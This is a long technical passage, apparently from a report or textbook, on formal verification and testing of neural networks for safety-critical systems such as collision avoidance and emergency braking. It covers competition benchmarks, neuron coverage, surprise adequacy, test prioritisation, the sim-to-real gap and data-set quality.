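The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each of which checks one property of one collision-avoidance network. Four properties are checked on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. The time limit is 116 seconds per instance. Early verifiers took between seconds and days, and did not finish some instances. In 2025 three tools solved all 186, and in 2026 PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Speed is therefore no longer the obstacle for networks of this size. But 47 of the 186 instances, about a quarter, ended in a counterexample, which means that the prototype network violates the property.

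The largest network in the regular track is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances in 2026. The properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. A proof about one pixel holds the other 150,525 input values fixed.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The benchmark TLLVerifyBench includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance in 2026. The vision transformers in another benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters but 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 instances. This fits the theory, in which the number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

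MetaRoom is closer to a real perception task. Its networks classify objects in 32-by-56-pixel images from an indoor robot's camera, and the property to verify is that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly, for example by 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances in 2026, but an engineer would need to combine a very large number of such proofs to cover one step across a room.

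Part of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark encodes motion. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the tool must consider every combination within those ranges. Most of these combinations are images that no camera position would produce.

### Networks that steer a moving system

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers sequences of decisions instead of single outputs. Its networks run in a closed loop, where the network's output moves a vehicle or machine and the new state becomes the next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools.

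A tool of this kind starts from a set of possible states. It bounds the commands the network can give in any of those states, then bounds where the system can be at the end of one control period, and repeats. The excess in each bound carries over into the next step, so after many steps the calculated set can overlap the unsafe region even though the real system never enters it.

One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap between the cars must never be smaller than

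$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}},$$

where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the following car's speed. At 30 metres per second that is 52 metres. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a proof spans 50 decisions. This property is much closer to a safety requirement than anything about a single output. However, it covers only starting speeds between 30 and 30.2 metres per second for the following car and between 32 and 32.2 for the car in front, with an initial gap of 79 to 100 metres.

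VerticalCAS also appears in ARCH-COMP as a closed loop, with a new advisory every second. The proof has to include models of the pilot, who may choose among a few accelerations after each advisory, and the intruder, which is assumed to fly level towards the aircraft. The proof therefore doesn't cover an intruder that climbs. The tools also simplify the benchmarks. For example, immrax treats every controller as if it acted continuously, although the benchmarks specify controllers that hold each command until the next control period.

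Another way to prove a controller safe, without following the system step by step, is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves. In VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark, a second network, called a safety certificate, marks the set. The verifier has to show that every state in the set meets the safety constraints and that the controller keeps the system inside it. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six, and the other tools settled fewer. The systems in the benchmark have two to six state variables.

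Another benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simplified, two-dimensional quadrotor. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances in both years. The whole network has 275 parameters and includes a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's physics. The proof therefore applies to this learned model, and somebody still has to measure how much the model differs from the real aircraft.

### When the property is not the requirement

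A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust around every image without a pedestrian. Robustness proofs are therefore useful only alongside tests showing that the network also classifies other images correctly.

The competition's object-detection benchmark, based on a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2, has a more specific property, which is that under any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes must still identify the same object with enough confidence. This addresses missed objects but doesn't restrict additional boxes. A detector that also reported a pedestrian on an empty road would pass, even though such a "ghost" is one of the two hazards for an emergency braking system like SMIRK.

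Sometimes engineers know the requirement but cannot express it in the tools' input language. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, had no trigonometric functions and no way to relate several networks to one another. A power-grid benchmark that checks whether a network's plans obey the physical laws of alternating current therefore had to include the equations in the network itself, as extra layers. A database benchmark replaced a tree of small networks with one large network because the tools could not handle the step that chooses between the small ones, so any proof applies to the large network and not to the original tree.

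VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes several of these limits by allowing nonlinear operations and properties that involve more than one network. Ladner and colleagues report that all regular benchmarks now come in this version. Closed-loop verification also helps, because it lets engineers directly state a requirement such as a minimum distance. Neither helps with a requirement that nobody can write down, such as recognising every pedestrian.

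### Why pixel limits do not describe fog or snow

Most robustness proofs for images assume that no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The vision-transformer benchmark allows a change of one level on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Fog changes most pixels by far more than that, but in a coordinated way, because it lowers contrast more for distant objects. Snow covers some pixels completely and leaves others unchanged.

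Raising the limit on pixel changes does not solve the problem. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5. Every image can then be turned into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that gives two images different labels cannot be robust on both. Even at much smaller limits, the set contains images in which a person could not recognise anything. This is because it includes every combination of pixel changes within the limit, yet it still leaves out changes caused by weather.

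The developers of Marabou proposed describing realistic changes with a second network. They trained a generative model that takes an image and a short list of numbers, which control the kind and strength of the alteration, and produces an altered image. The verifier receives the generative model and the classifier joined into one network, and must show that the classifier is right for every altered image within a range of those numbers. In the competition's version, the images are handwritten digits and the alteration is a shear, or slant. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

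In a similar benchmark, a controller network uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The benchmark adds an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 instances in 2026, which would be infeasible if each pixel varied independently.

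These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it has learned thin fog from a few hundred photographs, a proof about its output does not extend to dense fog and may not hold for other thin fog. Engineers can determine how well the generator represents real weather only with data and tests. Still, they can compare a condition such as "all slants up to this angle" with an operational design domain, which they cannot do with "no pixel changes by more than one level."

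### Perception networks and foundation models

The perception networks in VNN-COMP are much smaller and less accurate than the ones in real products. The two vision transformers have two and three layers and classify about 60% of small test images correctly. The YOLO benchmark uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and replaces most of the original detector with a much smaller network. α,β-CROWN still left six of the YOLO benchmark's 72 instances unsolved in 2026.

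The vision transformer benchmark also shows how hard it is to check a tool's answers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points. It may have a better method for this kind of network. But the benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

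A classifier can be accurate without being provably robust. One benchmark contains compact traffic-sign classifiers designed for cheap hardware, with weights of only +1 or −1. The best recognises 96% of German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 in 2025 and 36 in 2026.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually costs accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition and checked them with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

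| Images and permitted change per pixel | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes of small images. When pixel values can change by up to eight levels on the 0-255 scale, which a person would barely notice, proofs guarantee the correct classification for about a third of the images. The same classifier misclassifies more than 40% of the unaltered images, which is too many for use in a car.

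Proof tools are even further from verifying foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, covers requests for medical advice and chatbots that must admit to being machines. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A separate classifier with 128 hidden neurons then labels the list. The tools verify only this classifier, not the language model. The benchmark's proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but another rewording may land outside it. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662.

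Sasaki and colleagues also write that these methods do not yet work on the very large networks used in many real applications. One response is to leave the large model unverified and prove something about a small component that limits its effects, such as a filter on its inputs. The researchers who proposed safeNLP suggest using their classifiers this way. The safety argument then depends on the filter catching every dangerous case.

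### Ideal arithmetic and real hardware

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order gives 1. If the computer adds the last two first, the result is 0, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away. Processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

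In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT.

The strict scoring had hidden errors. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties and SobolBox for proofs of 795, so at least 362 properties counted as both false and proved. In another benchmark, SoundnessBench, all 50 properties were false by design. CORA reported 18 of them as proved and NeuralSAT 12, and both tools earned points for these false results under the strict scoring.

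For 2026 the organisers fixed a reference environment in which they replay every counterexample. The input must now meet the specification exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Two tools can therefore still receive credit for opposite results on the same instance. This must have happened at least once among the 50 cruise-control instances, since α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples.

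Rounding matters mainly where a property holds by a tiny margin. Engineers can require a larger margin, for instance that the right advisory beats every other by 0.01, and then show that rounding never shifts a score by that much. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor. Neither measure protects against bugs in a verifier, which caused some of the competition's wrong answers. The organisers eventually want tools to output each proof in full, which would let a smaller, simpler program check it.

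### The code around the model and the converted model

Even when a proof about a network is correct, errors in the surrounding code can make the system unsafe. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities by computing $e^{s}$ for each score $s$ and dividing by the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{89}$ is too large to store and becomes "infinity". Dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number" (NaN), and checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false. A rule that brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.5 would then fail to brake, without any error message.

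Static analysers for ordinary code, such as Astrée, can rule out numeric overflow. If all scores lie between −20 and 20, for example, their exponentials cannot overflow, and a network verifier can supply that range. Analysers also look for out-of-bounds access, which can happen when a detector reports a box that extends past the edge of the image and the next routine tries to crop the image to that box. In C, the program may then read unrelated memory.

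Software verifiers are mature for some languages. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition for these tools. The results page, SV-COMP (2026), lists Symbiotic first for memory safety in C, followed by CPAchecker. The competition also has a category for overflow, but it does not cover Python, the language of most machine-learning code.

Python is hard to analyse because much is settled only when the program runs. The expression `a + b` may add two numbers, add two arrays element by element or join two pieces of text, depending on what the variables hold. Array sizes are usually not declared either. Compiled libraries do the heavy computation, which an analyser of Python code does not cover. Some mistakes cause no error. For example, the index −1, which is out of bounds in C, returns the last element of a Python list. For a safety-critical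 product, developers can use Python only for training and put C code on the vehicle, which the established analysers can check.

To save memory and power, developers often replace a network's 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding shifts each weight by up to 0.004. A neuron with 50 inputs between 0 and 1 can then be off by almost 0.2, and the errors carry over into the next layer. A proof about the original network doesn't cover the compressed one unless it includes a margin for these errors.

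Engineers can instead verify the network after conversion. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) shows how to run α,β-CROWN from a commercial toolbox on networks in ONNX, a common exchange format. This catches errors made in exporting the model to that format, but not errors in later steps such as compression or the generation of C code. Another option is to prove that the original network $f$ and the converted network $g$ never differ by more than a stated amount:

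$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express properties of this kind because it allows two networks in one specification. Conversion can change each score by at most $\delta$, so if the original network satisfies its property with a gap of more than $2\delta$ between the best score and the next, the converted network selects the same advisory.

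## Testing a trained model by running it

Nobody can write "finds every pedestrian" in a form that a verifier can check, so developers of perception components run the model on examples and count its mistakes. They begin with the held-out test set. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish it from validation data, which developers use repeatedly during training to adjust the learning algorithm. After enough adjustments, a model may fit its validation data unusually well, so only fresh examples give a fair estimate of how often it makes mistakes. Even that estimate applies only to inputs that resemble the test set.

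### Averages and subgroups

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them at night. Recall is the share of these pedestrians that the detector finds.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 9,310 | 98% |
| Night | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,610 | 96.1% |

This detector would meet a requirement to find 93% of pedestrians, yet it misses two out of five at night. Its overall recall also depends on the mix of day and night. If a quarter of the pedestrians the car encounters in use appear at night, the same model's recall drops to 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 60% = 88.5%. With separate figures for each condition, an engineer can recalculate the total for any mix.

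The night-time figure is an average, so recall may be much lower in rain or for children in dark clothing. But recall is hard to measure for small groups. If only ten of the 500 night-time pedestrians are children in dark clothing, one extra miss lowers their recall by ten percentage points. Testers also have to think of a condition before they can report on it. Both problems lead them to make new tests.

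### Making tests and judging the output

A new input has no label, so every method of generating tests needs an oracle, a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. Slightly darkening a picture of a road should not change the steering angle, and mirroring a picture of an empty road should reverse it. The test fails if the network's outputs for the original and changed pictures are not related as expected, so testers don't need to know the correct angle. *DeepTest* (2017) describes a tool that tests steering networks this way. A later tool, DeepRoad, uses a generative network to add rain or snow to pictures of clear roads.

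The oracle is no longer valid when an image is changed too much. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined images that DeepTest and a similar tool had produced from driving scenes. Many were completely white but still had the original steering angle as the right answer, so a model's failure on them is not evidence of how well it drives.

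Adversarial search looks for a small change $\delta$ to a labelled input $x$ that makes the network wrong. One standard method, projected gradient descent, follows the gradient of the network's error $L$ to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the original label. The oracle is the assumption that a change this small cannot alter the right answer. The search covers the same set of inputs as a local robustness proof, so a success is a counterexample to robustness. If the search finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist.

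Coverage-guided fuzzing makes many random changes to its inputs, keeps the changed inputs that produce new internal states in the network, and changes those again. DeepHunter, one of the tools listed in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), works this way. Coverage does not show whether an output is wrong, so a fuzzer also needs an oracle, such as the original label or a disagreement between several models.

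Scenario search in simulation varies the whole situation rather than the pixels of an image. For an emergency braking system, the tester might vary the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, speed and direction. An algorithm runs each scenario, measures how close the car came to the pedestrian, and picks the next scenario to reduce that distance. A collision counts as a failure, and so does braking when no collision was imminent. The simulator provides the position of every object, so nobody has to label images. The method also captures the effect of consecutive errors, which matters because failing to detect a pedestrian in one image may be harmless, but failing in ten in a row is not.

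In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces a fault and checks whether the whole system stays safe. The tester can black out part of the camera image, freeze it for half a second or corrupt a stored weight. The detector may well fail, in which case the test passes only if another part of the system compensates, for instance if the runtime monitor raises an alarm in time.

Engineers can also evaluate a test set with mutation testing. They make faulty copies of a model, called mutants, for example by putting a common programming mistake in the training code. A good test set exposes, or "kills", many of the mutants.

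### Neuron coverage

Computers can generate tests without end, so testers want a measure of when they have done enough. Code coverage is no help, because a single input runs practically all of a network's code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. For a test set $T$, a network with the set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \text{there is an } x \in T \text{ with } \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

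A neuron counts as covered once any test pushes its output above $t$. In a network with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, $y = h_1 + h_2$ and $t = 0$, the input $(1, 0)$ activates $h_1$ and $y$, so coverage is two thirds. Adding $(0, 1)$ raises it to 100%, although the two tests show very little about the outputs for inputs between them.

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold $t$. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at $t = 0$ and 17% at $t = 0.75$. Later variants are more fine-grained. For example, k-multisection coverage divides the range of values each neuron took during training into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach.

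Other variants imitate modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the aviation software standard DO-178C requires, according to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021). MC/DC demands tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

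*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies this to networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. For every pair of a condition neuron and a decision neuron, sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off while the others in the condition neuron's layer stay as they were. In the small network, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ meet this requirement for $h_1$ and $y$ because $h_1$ switches off, $h_2$ stays off, and $y$ falls from 1 to 0. The other criteria in this family, which *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, replace one or both of the switches with a sufficiently large change in value.

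An ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has 12,500 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. Large vision networks have far more, which makes coverage criteria based on these pairs very slow to compute. Even so, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that such criteria are more likely than others to enter certification procedures, because they resemble established measures. It therefore matters whether they find faults.

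### The original claim for coverage

Pei and colleagues argued that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, so the share of neurons that the tests activate indicates how many of the learned rules they have exercised. In each of the 15 networks they tested, ten random inputs ran all of the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

Their tool, DeepXplore, needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that all of them assign to the same class $c$, picks one network $j$, and changes the input step by step to increase

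$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms favor inputs on which network $j$ disagrees with the rest, and the last favors inputs that add coverage. DeepXplore uses disagreement as its oracle, since at most one of two different classes can be right. It therefore misses any error that all the networks share.

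Three steering networks scored above 99.9% on their ordinary test data, by a measure derived from the squared error in the steering angle. Yet from 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore produced between 1,720 and 1,930 altered images per network that revealed a difference in behaviour hidden by the high average accuracy.

However, in three experiments on handwritten digits, switching on the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%, for example from 871 to 776, and raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues considered the term worthwhile because it made the altered images more diverse, and many disagreements can have the same cause. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the starting image, and a larger change does not necessarily reveal a different kind of fault.

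*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) similarly concluded that, for coverage-based testing in general, the reported success at finding faults probably came from the adversarial search rather than from high coverage.

### Controlled studies of coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the claim by deliberately increasing coverage. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards more even activity across a layer's neurons. They varied the weight of this term from zero to 100,000 and applied the attacks to sets of 100 images. Across six image classifiers and two steering networks, this produced 2,095 test sets.

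For each network, attack and coverage threshold, they calculated how coverage correlated with what share of the test inputs the network got wrong, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong outputs | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
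| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

"Strong" means a correlation of at least 0.7. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% with the term at its highest weight, so rewarding coverage made wrong outputs harder to find.

Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that coverage can rise for the wrong reason. They started with 30 images of each handwritten digit, all of which the network recognised. After the search had raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, and the search had increased coverage largely by making the network classify other digits as 8s.

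Critics also question whether tests should aim to activate every neuron. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image that contains both covers both neurons, so this goal gives the tester no reason to try a stop sign without a vehicle. A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ patterns of activity, but a test set can reach full coverage with only one, the pattern in which every neuron is active.

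*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in the earlier experiments that had favoured coverage. Those experiments added adversarial inputs to a test set and found that coverage rose, but adding any inputs can raise it. A set of 5,000 ordinary images gave k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

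They then checked whether coverage rose with the share of adversarial inputs, by comparing test sets of equal size that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They did this for nine combinations of data and network, including steering and speech recognition. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was positive and at least moderate (0.4 or more) in only one of 29 cases, and negative in 13.

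Both studies relied mainly on adversarial inputs, which are only one kind of fault. Coverage might still help to find other kinds, such as mistakes in the training code. But the studies leave little reason to accept a high coverage figure as evidence of safety.

### Surprise adequacy

In 2019 Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise adequacy, a measure of how much a network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. The method records the activation trace $a(x)$, a list of the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer, for the test input and every training input.

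The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces of the predicted class lie around the test trace. The lower the density, the greater the surprise. The distance-based version finds the nearest training trace of the predicted class, from input $x_a$, and then the trace nearest to that one from any other class, from input $x_b$:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a) - a(x_b)\rVert}.$$

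If a test trace is 2 units from its own class, and that class is 4 units from the other class, the surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. If the test trace is 6 units from its own class instead, the surprise is 6/4, or 1.5, and the network's answer has little support in the training data.

To turn these scores into a coverage measure, the tester divides the range of surprise into sections and counts how many sections the test set reaches. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood-based version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs in five of their nine combinations, which was far better than neuron coverage did. The correlations were between 0.71 and 0.99 on the two steering networks but close to zero on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

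The measure is also sensitive to the upper limit beyond which inputs count as irrelevant. Testers have to choose this limit, and there is no rule for setting it. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for a digit classifier dropped from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. Part of the problem is that the measure counts sections. If many adversarial inputs are all very surprising to a similar degree, they fall into the same few sections and add almost nothing to the count.

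### Does any measure predict faults?

Two of the inventors of surprise adequacy also worked on a recent critique of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023 that measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. Adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The criterion's designers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.4%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

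Kim and colleagues object to treating coverage as a measure of fault-finding, because a set of unusual cases may expose many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour. They tried mutation testing as an alternative to adversarial inputs. An ordinary test set killed 44 of 101 mutants. A version with small adversarial changes that did not alter the original model's answers killed 46, although Neural Coverage's designers had assumed such inputs were weak tests. There is not yet a comprehensive collection of real faults that would allow a fairer comparison.

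Other researchers have turned to a more modest task. Labelling is expensive, so they rank unlabelled inputs and ask people to check the most suspicious ones first. A common score for such a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). With $N$ inputs, of which $M$ are faults at positions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ in the ranking,

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}.$$

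With two faults among ten inputs, the score is 90% if the faults come first and 10% if they come last. A random order averages 50%. For $M$ faults among $N$ inputs, the best possible score is $1 - M/(2N)$, so if half the inputs are faults, a perfect ranking scores only 75%.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on four image and two text collections, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Choosing the input that added the most neuron coverage at each step scored between 49% and 51% in all 18 settings, no better than chance. Ranking inputs by how many neurons they activated gave erratic results, from 25% to 69%. The surprise-based rankings scored between 49% and 61%, but they used surprise in its coverage form, and the raw surprise scores might have done better.

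Simple measures of the network's own uncertainty did much better on clean data. One of them ranks inputs by the gap between the two highest class probabilities, smallest first, so an input with probabilities of 51% and 49% comes before one with a top probability of 99%. Four such measures scored between 77% and 91% on the clean data sets. They scored about 50% on three of the four adversarial image sets, because adversarial inputs can make a network give wrong answers with high confidence.

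These rankings generally handle confident errors poorly. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) observes that most methods assume wrong predictions come with low confidence. If a detector is 99% sure that the road is empty when a child is standing on it, the image goes to the bottom of the list, and a tester with a limited budget never checks it.

Li and colleagues propose a method that combines two scores. The first is high when another class fits the input almost as well as the predicted class, and the second is high when the input is far from the predicted class's training examples. The method ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. On the three adversarial sets where simple uncertainty failed, it scored 67%, 56% and 66%.

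Low confidence predicts ordinary errors fairly well, but neuron coverage does not. The comparison included clothing, animals, house numbers and news articles, but no driving or flying tasks. Testing the top-ranked inputs also cannot give the model's overall failure rate, because those inputs were selected as likely to fail.

### The gap between simulation and reality

SMIRK exists only in a simulator, so the figures in its safety argument come from tests on simulated pedestrians. Real cameras add glare, noise and motion blur, real tyres slip, and real people hesitate halfway across the road. A detector may do well in simulation because the pedestrians there have unnaturally sharp outlines, or fail there because of a texture that no real coat has.

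An engineer could measure the gap between simulated and real road scenes with the Fréchet inception distance, which Harel-Canada and colleagues used to judge how natural their test images looked. This method feeds both sets of images through a network trained on ordinary photographs, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's internal features for each set, and calculates how far apart the two distributions are. But a pedestrian detector may react to details that this network ignores, so a small distance does not guarantee that the detector will behave the same way on both sets.

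Running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track is more informative than comparing overall failure rates, because it shows whether the same scenarios fail in both. Suppose a braking system fails in 20 of 200 scenarios in simulation and in 18 of the same 200 on the track. The failure rates are close, at 10% and 9%. But if only five scenarios fail in both, the simulator has missed 13 of the 18 real failures, and 15 of its 20 failures are false alarms. It estimates the failure rate well for this mix of scenarios but predicts poorly which situations are dangerous.

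Track tests are slow and expensive, so developers can repeat only a small part of what they simulate. The sample has to include scenarios that the system passed in simulation. Repeating only the failures would show whether they are real, but it would not reveal the 13 failures that the simulator missed.

### What a test result proves

A failed test proves that the component can go wrong, provided that the expected answer is right and the input can occur within the operational design domain. One such failure refutes a requirement that must hold in every case, but it gives little information about how often the component fails. DeepXplore found 1,930 differences from 2,000 starting images, but it was searching for them, so the result does not mean that a steering network is wrong 96% of the time.

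A passed test proves only that the output was right for that input. Many passed tests can support a claim about the failure rate, but only if the testers chose inputs that reflect real use. Even then, the tests cannot show that no dangerous input exists. In one example from Pei and colleagues, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

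## Measuring whether the data cover the operating conditions

If a steering network turns into the guardrail in poor light, a test set without dark pictures will not reveal the fault. Engineers cannot tell from the network's score that these pictures are missing, so they also examine which conditions the data contain, in what proportions, and with what labels.

### Properties of a data set

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles, names nine properties that data for safety work should have. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) lists them as accuracy, completeness, correctness (or fidelity), independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It adds portability, understandability and auditability from ISO/IEC 5259-1,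 the first part of a standard on data quality. Several of these properties concern record-keeping, such as traceability, which means that an engineer can find out where each item came from. Label accuracy, completeness, representativeness and the independence of test data from training data are the properties that engineers can measure and that most affect how far a test result can be trusted.

Label accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Engineers can estimate it by asking experts to relabel a random sample. If the experts find 20 errors in 1,000 images, the error rate of the whole set is probably between 1% and 3%. Errors on this scale limit what a test can show. Suppose the labellers overlooked a pedestrian in 2% of the images. A perfect detector would find these people, but the test would record false detections in 2% of the images, twenty times the 0.1% that SMIRK's requirements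 allow. If a detector overlooks the same people as the labellers did, the test counts its mistakes as correct outputs.

Completeness has two meanings. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues describe a data-quality measure for the US Army that depends on how many entries are missing from a table. Under ISO/PAS 8800, complete data must cover the defined range of inputs, the safety-critical situations and plausible disturbances. A data set with every field filled in can therefore be complete in the Army's sense but contain no pictures taken at night.

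Simple counts do not show whether the data cover the operating conditions either. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how to verify a data set with a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 annotated images of one empty street would meet this requirement.

A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in operation. If 1% of a car's driving takes place in fog, a dataset with one foggy picture in 10,000 includes fog but under-represents it a hundredfold.

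Test data are no longer independent when information from the training data leaks into them, which can easily happen by accident with video. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second on a car travelling at 50 km/h takes one every 46 centimetres. If developers shuffle the pictures and put 80% into the training set and 20% into the test set, 96% of the test pictures will have the picture taken just before or just after them in the training set, so a network can score well by memorising the street.

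Splitting the data by whole drives avoids this unless the drives pass through the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this problem in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets that researchers use to train road-mapping networks. Both include the same places in their training and test sets. When researchers separated the sets geographically, performance fell significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which network designs work best became doubtful. Another group looks for leaks with perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that are similar for similar images.

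### Counting combinations of conditions

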